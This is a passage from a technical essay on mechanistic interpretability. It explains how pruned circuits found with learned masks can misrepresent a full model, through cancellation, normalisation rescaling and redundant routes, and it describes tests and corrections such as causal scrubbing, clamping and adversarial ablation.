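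The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds this somewhat reassuring, but still thinks the nonsense task's 30 is worryingly few. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with their size, so the nonsense task gave the optimiser far more circuits to choose from. If a two-layer model with 1,024 channels has the same proportions as the Python models, it has 22,528 nodes. There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 10 of them and about 10⁹⁸ ways to choose 30.

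Part of the nonsense circuit probably reflects computation the model normally does. The model has to represent a name's gender to choose pronouns, so mask training could reuse that representation and only had to find a path from it to the wrong words. A low task loss can therefore show that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information for the task.

Zhang used mean ablation in a similar control on the vision transformer from the previous section. The mask had to make the model assign images of one class to an unrelated class. It succeeded on 92.9% of new images while keeping 19.0% of the nodes. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, so that there was no rule to learn, accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance. The masks could redirect distinctions the model already made, but they could not make it learn arbitrary labels in a way that generalized to new images. Zhang's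 circuits had thousands of nodes, so this is weaker evidence about circuits of 10 or 30 nodes, but it shows that the problem also occurs without zero ablation.

One of Drori's circuits for the ordinary pronoun task used a single attention head. In the full model, this head attended strongly from the last token to the name, as one would expect. But the circuit included none of the head's query or key nodes, so in the pruned model the head attended equally to every token.

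The pruned model could still do the task because the value nodes it kept are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Averaging them over the prompt gives a weaker version of the same signal. In a seven-token prompt, for example, the name would get a seventh of the attention instead of nearly all of it. The circuit correctly identifies what information the head moves but omits how the head comes to attend to the name.

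Mean ablation would not necessarily prevent this. It sets a removed key to the same value at every token, so if the mask removes all of a head's keys, every token gets the same score and the attention is again uniform. The circuit would have to keep the keys only if uniform attention made the signal too weak to reach the target loss.

**Nodes that change their meaning.** Drori compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning and gives three examples.

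| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A node in layer 0 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| A write from attention in layer 1 | Its sign at the last token gives the gender of the first name | Its value at the last token does not depend on the first name |
| A write from the MLP in layer 1 | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Its value at the end of a sentence does not indicate whether the sentence is a question |

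The first case is the mildest. Male names give a higher value than female names in both models, so pruning may have only shifted the node's activation on names by a constant. In the other two cases, the node carries information in the pruned model that it does not carry in the full one. This can happen when a later node reads the sum of the two cancelling nodes. It receives zero in the full model, but after the mask removes B, it receives 3*g* and looks like a gender detector.

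Pruning can even reverse a node's role. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, choosing them by magnitude. This left all 26 attention heads in the known circuit for the names task in place, but the heads that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one. Accuracy fell to 17.7%, while guessing between the two names would give 50%. Faumi was studying compression, so nothing in the procedure selected for this reversal. Pruning that optimises for a task can select whichever changes help, so labelling a node from its activations in the pruned model is risky.

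Different pruning runs can produce circuits that follow different rules. The fourth test again used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender of the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender, a case that Drori's pruning prompts left out.

Drori pruned the model with 3,072 channels 100 times, changing the initial mask and the order of the data. In 77 of these runs, pruning produced a circuit with a loss below 0.15 nats. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, but many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they followed the second rule.

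These circuits may have amplified a weak rule that exists in the model. Suppose the two rules both add to the lead of the right pronoun when the names differ in gender, and oppose each other when the genders match. An accuracy of 89%, read as a probability, corresponds to a lead of about 2.1 logits, and 81% to about 1.45, so the first rule would contribute about 1.8 logits and the second about 0.3. A circuit that keeps only the second rule would have to amplify it about sixfold to reach a loss of 0.15. This is only one possible explanation of the gap between 89% and 81%, but it would explain how pruning can find a rule that the full model almost always overrides.

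The problem comes partly from the prompts, since same-gender examples would have ruled out the second rule. But a researcher who doesn't already know the model's rule may not think of prompts that distinguish it from the alternatives. Drori also warns that the 100 runs were less independent than they look, because they all used the same tuned settings, which may favour one kind of circuit.

### How normalisation magnifies a weak signal

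A pruned model can magnify a weak signal through normalisation. Before the output matrix reads the residual stream, the final normalisation layer divides the vector by its root mean square (RMS):

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ / √( (1/*d*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ² ),

where *d* is the number of channels. Removing most of the writes usually makes the vector smaller, so the divisor shrinks and whatever remains grows.

Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each write 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10. The vector's RMS is also 10, so the signal is 1 after normalisation, and the output matrix turns this into a lead of 3 logits. The mask then removes 18 of the 20 nodes, along with most of the other writes, and the RMS falls to 1.

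| | Total signal | Divisor | Signal after normalisation | Lead | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 20 nodes | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Pruned model, 2 nodes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Pruned model with the full model's divisor | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

Judging by the pruned model, 2 nodes seem to be enough, although they supply only a tenth of the signal in the full model. With the original divisor, the circuit would need 13 of the 20 nodes to reach a loss of 0.15. The 2 nodes are a real part of the mechanism, but the circuit makes a computation spread over 20 nodes look concentrated in 2.

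Drori found that the vector entering the final normalisation was smaller in his pruned models. When he reused the full model's normalisation divisors during pruning, the circuits were much larger at any given loss. This is strong evidence that normalisation was making circuits look smaller.

Normalisation can also hide the other failures. It can restore the strength of the signal from a name after uniform attention weakens it, and it can raise a minor rule to the strength of the main one after the main one is removed.

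Mean ablation can also shrink the vector that normalisation rescales. If a node has mean μ and standard deviation *s*, its average squared activation is μ² + *s*², and fixing the node at its mean leaves only μ². Zero ablation removes μ² as well, so it usually shrinks the vector more, but the difference is small for nodes whose mean is close to zero. Using mean ablation, Zhang found that circuits trained on image labels lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy in the dense vision transformer when normalisation used the full model's scale. In a model with 90% of its weights removed, they lost 11.3 points. Because the dense model depended more on rescaling, rescaling also distorted the comparison of circuit sizes between the models.

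Gao and colleagues' procedure can also magnify the final logits directly, because it fits a scale and a shift to them after pruning. In the last row of the table, multiplying the logits by 10 would raise the lead from 0.3 back to 3. Restoring the original divisors would therefore not be enough to prevent magnification if the circuit's loss is still measured after this fit.

### Masks that work on random weights

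Image classifiers provide older evidence that a mask can create an ability. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took networks with random weights and learned only which weights to set to zero. They used the term "supermask" for a mask that makes an untrained network perform better than chance.

The table gives their results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The masks in the first column come from a simple rule instead of being learned. A copy of the network is trained, and the mask keeps the original random values of the weights that became large in training without changing sign.

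| Test accuracy | Mask from a simple rule | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaled weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected network | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Photographs, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training. This is a serious problem for interpretability, because researchers use learned masks to find what ordinary training has already put into the weights. To correct for the missing weights, Zhou and colleagues also multiplied each layer's remaining weights by the total number of weights divided by the number kept, so the weights in a layer that kept a quarter of them became four times larger. This raised accuracy by 11 points in the deepest network. Normalisation makes a similar correction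 automatically when it magnifies what remains after pruning.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues extended the result to ImageNet, a much harder dataset of photographs. They scored every weight, kept a fixed percentage with the highest scores in each layer, and trained the scores with a straight-through estimator, much as Gao and colleagues train their masks. In a large image classifier with random weights (Wide ResNet-50), they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but equally accurate.

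They explain why such subnetworks should exist by counting. Let *q* be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork of a random network is good enough, and *S* the number of subnetworks. The probability that none is good enough is roughly

(1 − *q*)^*S*.

If *q* is 10⁻³⁰ and *S* is 10³¹, the probability that no subnetwork is good is about 0.00005, so a good one almost certainly exists. A network needs only 103 weights to have 10³¹ subnetworks. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights, so for networks of ordinary size the calculation is an intuition rather than a proof.

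Masking random weights can also produce a working language model. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model from one layer of random weights by applying a different mask to the same weights for each layer of the model. On two standard translation datasets, it scored 29.45 and 17.29 BLEU, a measure that compares a translation with human ones. With trained word embeddings, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, which are 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers.

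How much this matters for circuits depends on how many units the mask keeps. Zhou and colleagues' supermasks kept between 11% and 93% of the weights. Keeping only 10 nodes out of 22,528 gives the optimiser far less freedom. In Cao and colleagues' tests on BERT, masks also worked much less well on random weights than on trained ones, especially for parsing. Drori cites the results on random image classifiers as a reason for concern, but does not report pruning a random language model. Such a test would show how small a circuit the optimiser can find when there is no trained mechanism to discover.

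A commenter on Drori's post asked whether these results were just the lottery ticket hypothesis, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's proposal that a dense random network contains small subnetworks that can match its accuracy when trained on their own. The commenter compared the search to looking through randomly shaped pieces of metal until you find a usable screw. A screw's shape may still tell you about its purpose, even if you found it this way.

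Drori replied that lottery tickets still need training, whereas the subnetworks he had cited work with their random weights unchanged. Those results are closer to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis that Haider and colleagues mention, in which the subnetworks need no further training.

A circuit found in a trained model may be useful to study, and its nodes may do exactly what they appear to do in the pruned model. But we can't tell from the circuit alone how the full model performs the task, so we have to examine the full model as well.

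### What carries over to the Python circuits

Drori's results can't be assumed to hold for the circuits of Gao and colleagues. His sparse models have two layers and at most 1.3 million nonzero weights, and he trained them on English stories. Gao and colleagues used Python models, most with eight layers, and pruned them on 20 tasks instead of three. Drori also trained his sparse models with bridges to a dense model. He regrets this as an unnecessary complication but doesn't expect that it affected the results.

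The largest difference is that Drori used zero ablation, which he suspects made his circuits less faithful. It also made them smaller, but this may not hold in other models. A commenter on his post was surprised, because they had generally found smaller circuits with mean ablation. Cancellation, uniform attention and normalisation can all mislead under mean ablation too, and Zhang confirmed this experimentally for normalisation.

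Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit also correctly predicted that the full model would fail on stray brackets and long lists, although neither was part of the pruning task. Drori's misleading circuits lack such evidence, and Drori's second rule made the wrong prediction about same-gender prompts. The string circuit also has some support outside its task, because a constant query preserved most of the head's contribution on ordinary code. The circuit for a variable's type has no comparable test, so these objections apply most strongly to it.

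Drori attributes the failures to the pruning algorithm and says that his results have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. That seems right, because the failures come from how the mask is chosen and what happens to the nodes it removes. He also suggests checking attribution graphs, which trace how much each unit contributes to a particular answer. He expects them to be more faithful than his circuits because their pruning method does not directly minimise the loss on the final answer.

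## Testing a circuit and correcting the procedure

Tests of whether a circuit works like the full model differ greatly in what they can rule out. Researchers can also build some of these tests into mask training, so that training no longer rewards circuits that fail them.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Sufficiency is the weakest test, because mask training optimises for it directly. The usual score is also an average, which can hide large failures on individual inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model, measured by KL divergence under resample ablation. They tested three published circuits, for the names task, the years task and the completion of Python documentation. The circuits for names and documentation failed to behave like the full model even on harmless inputs from their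 own tasks. This check is easy to repeat by sorting the test prompts by divergence and reading the worst ones.

A random circuit of the same size shows how much of the performance comes from the number of nodes alone. Zhang made random circuits for the vision transformers by shuffling each mask within its location, so that each had, for example, as many MLP neurons as the trained circuit. The trained circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of images and the random ones on at most 67.9%. This control is useful for circuits of 11,000 nodes, but a random set of 12 nodes out of 180,224 would almost never connect the input to the output, so outperforming it means very little. Drori's nonsense task is a harder control for small circuits because it shows what the optimiser can build when the model has no mechanism for the task.

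To test necessity, Gao and colleagues set the circuit's own nodes to their means and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, although the circuits are a tiny fraction of the model. Removing the larger circuits, which also do the task better, hurt performance slightly more. A circuit made only of nodes that the model doesn't use for the task would fail this test.

A collapse in performance after removing a circuit is weaker evidence that the circuit is necessary when the model is fragile. Zhang ablated a random 10% of the nodes in several vision transformers. The dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and models with 90% removed kept 1% or 2%. In the models with 90% removed, almost any set of nodes of that size would pass the necessity test. The test should therefore compare the damage from removing a circuit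 with the damage from removing the same number of random nodes at the same locations.

A node can also be essential without any specific role in the task. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. On the prompt `<u,v`, the model gives the closing `>` a probability of 54.7%. Three pieces of the layer 3 attention output seemed to be involved. Removing two of them lowered the probability only to 49.8%, but removing the third destroyed the prediction. The researchers suspect this piece mostly keeps activations at their usual size.

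The model's predictions after the ablation can help test the proposed mechanism. When the same team removed two MLP pieces, the probability of `>` fell to 4.6%, and much of the lost probability went to other delimiters such as `)`. The model still represented that a delimiter was open, but no longer which one. In the quotation-mark task, a switch to the wrong quotation mark would likewise be better evidence for the proposed mechanism than a switch to an unrelated token.

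A wrong mechanism can pass both tests, as the example of two cancelling nodes showed. The tests use only two ablations, one of everything outside the circuit and one of everything inside it. If the circuit leaves out 180,000 nodes, there are 2^180,000 subsets of those nodes that could be ablated, and the sufficiency test covers only the one that contains them all.

### Causal scrubbing

Testing for sufficiency and necessity also doesn't check the labels that a researcher gives to the nodes. Chan and colleagues developed causal scrubbing, which tests both the labels and the omissions. Gao and colleagues summarise it as two conditions.

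1. If two values of a node have the same meaning according to the explanation, exchanging them must not affect performance.
2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes in the pretraining data must not affect performance.

One node in the bracket circuit has three different values: one outside lists, one in flat lists and one in nested lists. The label "inside a list" gives the values for flat and nested lists the same meaning, so exchanging them should not affect the answer. The exchange would change the answer from `]` to `]]`, so the label fails. The label "depth of nesting" passes this test because it gives the two values different meanings.

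As noted earlier, the circuits of Gao and colleagues do not fully meet this standard, and mean ablation is a weaker form of the second condition. Their experiment with two-valued nodes bears on the first condition. It reduces each node to the values *l* and *r* with a step function:

*ψ*(*x*) = *l* if *x* < (*l* + *r*)/2, and *r* otherwise.

To choose starting values, they try thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the node's lowest activation to its highest. For each threshold, *l* is the average of the activations below it and *r* is the average of those above. They keep the pair that does the least damage. Training then starts from the unchanged activation and gradually sharpens it into a step. If the task loss stays low, the size of the activation within each group doesn't matter for the task.

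Suppose the bracket node is 0 outside lists, 3 in flat lists and 8 in nested ones, and that all three are equally common.

| Starting threshold | Outside lists | Flat list | Nested list | Can it separate `]` from `]]`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | No |
| 4 or 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 | Yes |

The search would choose the second row, and the node would pass even though it has three meanings. Passing therefore shows that the task needs only one distinction from the node, and that distinction may not be the one in the label. The test is also lenient because the procedure chooses the two values that work best, while causal scrubbing would insert values that the node takes naturally.

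Reducing nodes to two values worked for only some tasks, a result Gao and colleagues describe as "some signs of life". It was generally easier in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights. They write that full confidence in a circuit will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict.

### Training on the model's own decisions

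Training a mask to give right answers rewards it for correcting the model's mistakes. In Zhang's vision transformer with 90% of its weights removed, circuits trained on the image labels separated their class from the others with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself. Since those circuits are more accurate than the model, they can't fully describe how it classifies images.

Zhang corrected the procedure by replacing the label with the full model's decision. For a class *c*, the target is 1 if the full model assigns the image to *c* and 0 otherwise, even when the model is wrong. The masked model's answer depends on two logits, the one for *c* and the highest one among all other classes. Training no longer rewards the mask for fixing the full model's mistakes, or for producing nonsense, since the mask can't be trained towards answers that the full model never gives.

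For a language model, the target could be whichever of the two candidate tokens the full model prefers, or one could minimise the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, as Li and Janson do. With either target, a circuit can still reach the model's decisions by a different method. For example, Drori's second pronoun rule gives the same answer as the first whenever the two names differ in gender, so it would still do well on those prompts.

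### Freezing and clamping normalisation

Drori froze normalisation by saving the full model's divisors for each batch and reusing them in the pruned model. This made his circuits larger but not reliably more faithful, so a circuit that can't use magnification can evidently still follow the wrong rule. Circuits found with frozen divisors did better on prompts where both names had the same gender, which pruning had never used, in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggested that the tuned settings might have been lucky in one model and unlucky in the other. He still considers freezing right in principle.

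Freezing can also make training unstable. Setting nodes to their means sometimes makes the vector at a token much larger than in the full model, and dividing it by the full model's small divisor then produces enormous numbers. When Zhang trained with exactly frozen divisors, nine circuits across three models collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang's solution was a clamp, which divides by

max(*s*_full, *s*_pruned),

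where *s*_full is the full model's divisor on the same input and *s*_pruned is the pruned model's own. The table gives two invented cases.

| | Full model's divisor | Pruned model's own divisor | Divisor when frozen | Divisor when clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning shrinks the vector | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Pruning enlarges the vector | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 |

In the first case, freezing and clamping both prevent the tenfold magnification. In the second, freezing leaves the vector 40 times larger than normalisation would usually allow, and the clamp brings it back to the normal size.

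The clamp also affected the comparison between models. On 20 classes, Zhang compared the dense model with two pruned models that had been retrained to imitate it. With the clamp, circuits were 0.77 percentage points larger than in the dense model when 70% of the weights were missing, and 0.29 points larger when 90% were missing. When Zhang evaluated the same masks without the clamp, the circuits were 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller than in the dense model. Removing the clamp therefore reversed the direction of both differences, though only the 0.77-point difference was clearly different from zero.

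A clamped circuit needs divisors from the full model, so it can't run by itself. This matters little if the aim is to explain the full model.

### Comparing circuits at equal fidelity

A circuit can be small because the model is simple or because the search stopped at a poorer imitation of it. Zhang therefore compared circuits that reproduce their own models equally well, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (*p* − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

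Here *p* is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a model assigns 30 of 100 images to a class. A circuit that never chooses the class agrees with the model on 70 images but has a κ of 0. A circuit that also chooses the class 30 times and agrees with the model on 90 images has a κ of 0.76.

For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ that any model's circuit reached and trimmed the other circuits to that level, dropping the nodes with the lowest mask parameters first. For the American alligator, the dense model's circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the worst circuit had 0.68. Trimming reduced the dense circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%. Matching on raw agreement instead of κ would have left the circuits of one heavily pruned model with 14.2% of its nodes rather than 15.9%.

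The order of the training examples had an even larger effect. When every pass through the data showed all images of the class before any others, that model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's. Shuffling the images reduced the difference to 1.46 points. Starting from a different random mask barely changed the result, so the order was responsible. Anyone comparing models should shuffle the examples and use the same order for all of them.

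Gao and colleagues matched their circuits on task loss, which measures how well a circuit predicts the right answer rather than how closely it agrees with the model. If a model's loss on a task is 0.3 nats, a circuit can reach 0.15 only by outperforming the model it is supposed to explain. Comparing each circuit with its own model's predictions would avoid this.

### Repairing a damaged model

Most tests of a circuit replace activations with artificial values. Zhang avoided this by damaging the model's weights and checking whether the circuit can be used to locate the damage. Zhang removed 70% of the dense vision transformer's weights without retraining, which badly hurt performance on some classes. For each class, Zhang then restored removed weights that connect two nodes of that class's circuit and left the rest of the model pruned.

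The circuits came from the undamaged model and contained about 4% of the weights in its layers. Accuracy on alligators had fallen from 92% to 48%, and restoring the alligator circuit's weights brought it back to 92%. The table gives results over all 100 classes for two ways of choosing which weights to remove. "Damage" is the drop in the log-probability of the right class.

| Weights put back | Damage undone, Wanda | Damage undone, smallest weights removed |
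|---|---|---|
| Inside the class's own circuit | 93% | 81% |
| Best of five importance scores for the class | 65% | 66% |
| Same number inside other classes' circuits or random sets of nodes | at most 42% | at most 42% |

In a stricter comparison, Zhang matched restored weights inside the circuit with restored weights outside it, by layer and by the score that had determined their removal. Restoring the weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage from Wanda, while restoring the matched weights outside it undid 8%.

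A restoration also has to avoid making the model misclassify images of other classes. Restoration using some weights chosen by their gradients raised the share of other images assigned to the class by 60 to 88 percentage points. Restoration using the circuits raised it by only 0.1 points.

This is strong evidence that the circuits contain weights their classes depend on, and it doesn't rely on mean ablation to measure the damage. But it only helps locate those weights and doesn't explain how they work. If a damaged model had lost two nodes that normally cancel each other, restoring only the helpful one would raise the score, so the test would not reveal that a circuit had left out the other. The circuits also contain thousands of nodes, which makes them hard to understand.

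### Removing nodes in every combination

The stricter definition of Bushnaq and colleagues, under which any combination of the discarded parts must be removable, also covers partial removal. In the notation used earlier, a node's mask entry becomes

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) · *r*,

where *g* is 1 for a node in the circuit and 0 for a discarded one, and *r* is a number between 0 and 1. Nodes in the circuit always stay fully on. A discarded node can be anywhere between its mean and its real activation. Ordinary pruning tests only the case where *r* is 0 for every discarded node.

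There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers sample them in two ways. Stochastic ablation draws each *r* at random. Adversarial ablation starts from some values of *r* and uses gradient ascent to find the ones that do the most damage. The researchers then use training to find a circuit that keeps working under both.

The cancelling nodes from the previous section show the difference. Node A adds 3 logits to the correct pronoun's lead, node B subtracts 3, and ten other nodes add 0.4 each. The table gives the task loss of three circuits under different ways of replacing the discarded nodes.

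| Discarded nodes | A alone | The ten nodes | A and five of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at their means | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Values from one other random prompt | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Values from a different random prompt for each node | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Random amounts of each real activation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Worst combination | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Stochastic ablation doesn't expose A here, because the ten helpful nodes are usually half on and compensate for B. In the simpler model where A and B are the only nodes, it would expose A by raising the loss from 0.05 to 0.26. The adversary exposes A in both models by turning B fully on and every other node outside the circuit off. With the target at 0.15 nats, the smallest circuit that meets it under the adversary is A with five of the ten helpful nodes. This circuit contains enough of the real mechanism to do the task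 even when B cancels A.

The ten nodes fail on their own, although they account for the full model's entire lead. Leaving out A and B is harmless only if both are off or both are on, and the adversary turns on only B. By Bushnaq and colleagues' standard, two nodes that cancel are both important if neither can be removed separately. Drawing each node's value from a different prompt also breaks the cancellation, which is one way strict resampling can reject a reasonable explanation.

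Stochastic and adversarial ablation should also reduce the need to freeze normalisation. They leave many discarded nodes partly on, which keeps the residual stream closer to its usual size, so normalisation magnifies it less.

### Limiting the adversary

An adversary that can freely choose which discarded nodes to keep on each prompt can break any circuit. Suppose that 100,000 discarded nodes each change the lead by 0.001 logits, in a random direction on each prompt. Together they normally change it by about 0.3 logits, which is harmless. But the adversary can keep only the 50,000 or so nodes that lower the lead, which together lower it by about 50 logits.

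One remedy is to make the adversary choose a single combination for a whole batch. A node's help on some prompts then partly offsets the harm it does on others. With 128 prompts, the average damage in this example falls from 50 logits to about 3.5. The remedy doesn't reduce the damage from a node like B, which opposes the right answer on every prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues shared the adversary's choices across the batch when they evaluated their decomposition.

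Limiting the number of ascent steps also helps. The KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the decomposed model's was 0.83 after 20 adversarial steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Deleting all the weight matrices gives about 67, so the decomposition was not robust to an adversary that takes many steps, even though its training included an adversary.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable, because it would rule out short descriptions that are right in almost every case. They have no firm rule for how much to require, but they suggest checking that the circuit survives the ablations one would realistically perform. A result under adversarial ablation therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of steps and the restrictions on the adversary.

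### Selecting nodes with and without an adversary

The same study shows how much the choice of ablation can change a circuit. The language model it used has 67 million parameters and gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the pieces of the weights behind this prediction, first with stochastic and adversarial ablation and then with neither. The first search kept 150 pieces and the second kept 6.

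| Treatment of the discarded pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces | Probability of "her", 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Removed together | 100% | 89.5% |
| Removed by random amounts | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Adversary chooses, 4 steps | 44.3% | below 0.05% |

The six pieces look excellent in the first two rows, and they still work when "princess" is replaced with "lady". Four of them carry the information that the princess is female to the last token, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. These are almost exactly the pieces with the strongest effects in the larger circuit, so they are real parts of the computation. But the six-piece circuit leaves out whatever normally suppresses competing predictions, so it makes the computation look much simpler than it is. A search with only stochastic ablation kept 14 pieces and failed just as badly against the adversary.

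A test on the closing-bracket prompt indicates that the adversary was not just exploiting noise. In the full model, removing the pieces of the layer 1 attention output lowered the probability of `>` from 54.7% to 1.5%, so the model depends on them. The researchers then removed the same pieces from a circuit of 158 pieces that they had selected with an adversary. When they tested the reduced circuit by removing all the discarded pieces together, the probability stayed near 100%, as if layer 1 attention did nothing. Under adversarial ablation, it fell to 2.1%, close to the result in the full model.

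Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects most work that learns masks without an adversary, which would include the circuits of Gao and colleagues. The effect is probably in the same direction there, since cancellation isn't specific to pieces of weights. Its size may differ, because Bushnaq and colleagues selected pieces separately for each prompt and token, which gives the optimiser much more freedom than a single mask for all prompts and tokens.

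One drawback is that the circuit is hard to understand. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces, and the drop to 44.3% suggests that even those are not quite the whole computation. Mask training would also be slower, since taking four ascent steps before each update would require roughly five times as much computation.

Their argument that explanations should combine leads to a test that takes less compute. If the circuit for one task is *S*₁ and the circuit for another is *S*₂, a model that keeps the nodes of both should still do both tasks. A circuit that works only because a node like B is missing will fail when combined with a circuit that includes B. The 20 circuits in the Python study form 190 pairs, and testing them requires no training.

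### A checklist

The order below puts cheap steps first, so that a bad circuit fails before anyone spends a day reading it.

1. Write prompts on which rival rules give different answers, and keep some of them out of training.
2. Train the mask to match the full model's own predictions, with shuffled examples and clamped normalisation.
3. Measure the loss on new prompts, before and after any recalibration of the logits, and read the prompts with the worst results.
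4. Compare the circuit's accuracy with the full model's. If the circuit does better, look for discarded nodes that oppose the right answer.
5. Run the same search on a nonsense version of the task, and treat the size of that circuit as a warning level for the real one.
6. Ablate the circuit in the full model. Compare the damage with that from equally many random nodes at the same locations, and note what the model predicts instead.
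7. Turn discarded nodes back on, first in random combinations, then by adding the circuits for other tasks, and finally with an adversary that makes one choice per batch. If the circuit fails, add these ablations to the training loss and start again from step 2.
8. Check each node's activations in the full model before giving it a label, then exchange values that have the same meaning under that label.
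9. Use the finished explanation to predict a mistake, and see whether the unpruned model makes it.

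## Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can pass all of these tests and still leave out part of how the model performs the behaviour. If the model has two routes to the same answer, a circuit with only one of them is still accurate, and the size penalty favours dropping the other.

### A missing route

Suppose nodes A and B both detect double quotes. Each has an activation of 1 if the string opened with a double quote and 0 if it opened with a single one, and their pretraining means are almost zero. A third node, R, reads both and computes

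R = min(1, A + B).

The double quote then leads the single quote by 8R − 4 logits, which is 4 when R is 1 and −4 when R is 0, so the right answer leads by 4 in both cases.

| Nodes set to their means in the full model | R after a double quote | R after a single quote | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.018 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.018 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.018 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 2.02 |
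| A and R | 0 | 0 | 2.02 |

Removing B from a circuit of A, B and R leaves the task loss unchanged and lowers the penalty by 0.0001 nats, so training can drop B. The resulting circuit correctly shows that A passes the type of quote to R, but it omits B, which does the same on every prompt. Disabling A alone would therefore not change how the model closes strings.

The necessity test misses this because ablating the circuit removes R, and B can't affect the output without R (last row). An adversary that turns B on and off also finds nothing, because B never changes the value of R while A is on.

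Ablating the circuit's nodes one at a time reveals the problem. Removing A raises the loss to 2.02 in the pruned model but has no effect in the full one, so something outside the circuit must do the same job. When Gao and colleagues ablated whole circuits, performance collapsed. This is evidence against a second route that bypasses the circuit entirely, but not against one that joins it partway.

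The target loss can also make a node look redundant. Suppose nodes A and B each add 3 logits directly to the right answer. Together they give a loss of 0.002 nats, and either one alone gives 0.049. Adding the second node lowers the loss by much more than its penalty, so training keeps both. But the search for the smallest circuit with a loss below 0.15 nats then drops one of them.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

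*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes three ways a node can combine its inputs. In the table, *x* is the sum of two inputs. Each input is 1 when present, except the ADDER's second input, which is 1.5.

| Gate | Output | Both inputs | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, *x* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
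| ADDER | max(0, *x*) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

R in the example above is an OR gate. A learned mask recovers every input to an AND or ADDER gate, because removing any of them changes the output, but it keeps only one input to an OR gate. In a toy transformer with two attention heads, the mask's initial values determined which input it kept, and attribution ranking found neither input.

In real models, the components that the mask misses may mostly duplicate the function of ones it keeps. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. A circuit with one input per OR gate could therefore describe the steps of the computation correctly but miss some of the components that carry them out.

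The study addresses this by searching in two directions. The usual search applies counterfactual patching outside the circuit and requires the answer to stay the same. The reverse search runs the altered prompt, replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the original prompt, and requires the original answer not to return.

In the example, suppose the original string has double quotes and the altered one has single quotes. If the circuit contains only A and R, restoring B sets R to 1 and brings back the double quote, so the circuit must include B. The reverse search alone would keep only one input to each AND gate, because blocking one input is enough to keep the gate off. The training objective therefore combines both directions.

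Circuits found with the combined objective were about as faithful as before at the same size, and removing them damaged the model more. They also varied less across 30 random seeds. On the names task, pairs of 1,000-edge circuits found by Edge Pruning differed by about 90 fewer edges on average.

These tests used edges between components of GPT-2 Small, so the benefit for single neurons is unknown. The method also needs paired prompts, and it doesn't identify other kinds of gate, such as one that is on only when its inputs differ.

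### Requiring the rest of the model to fail

Another remedy is to penalise a circuit if the model can still do the task without it. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, built this into DiscoGP, the zero-ablation method mentioned earlier. Its objective is

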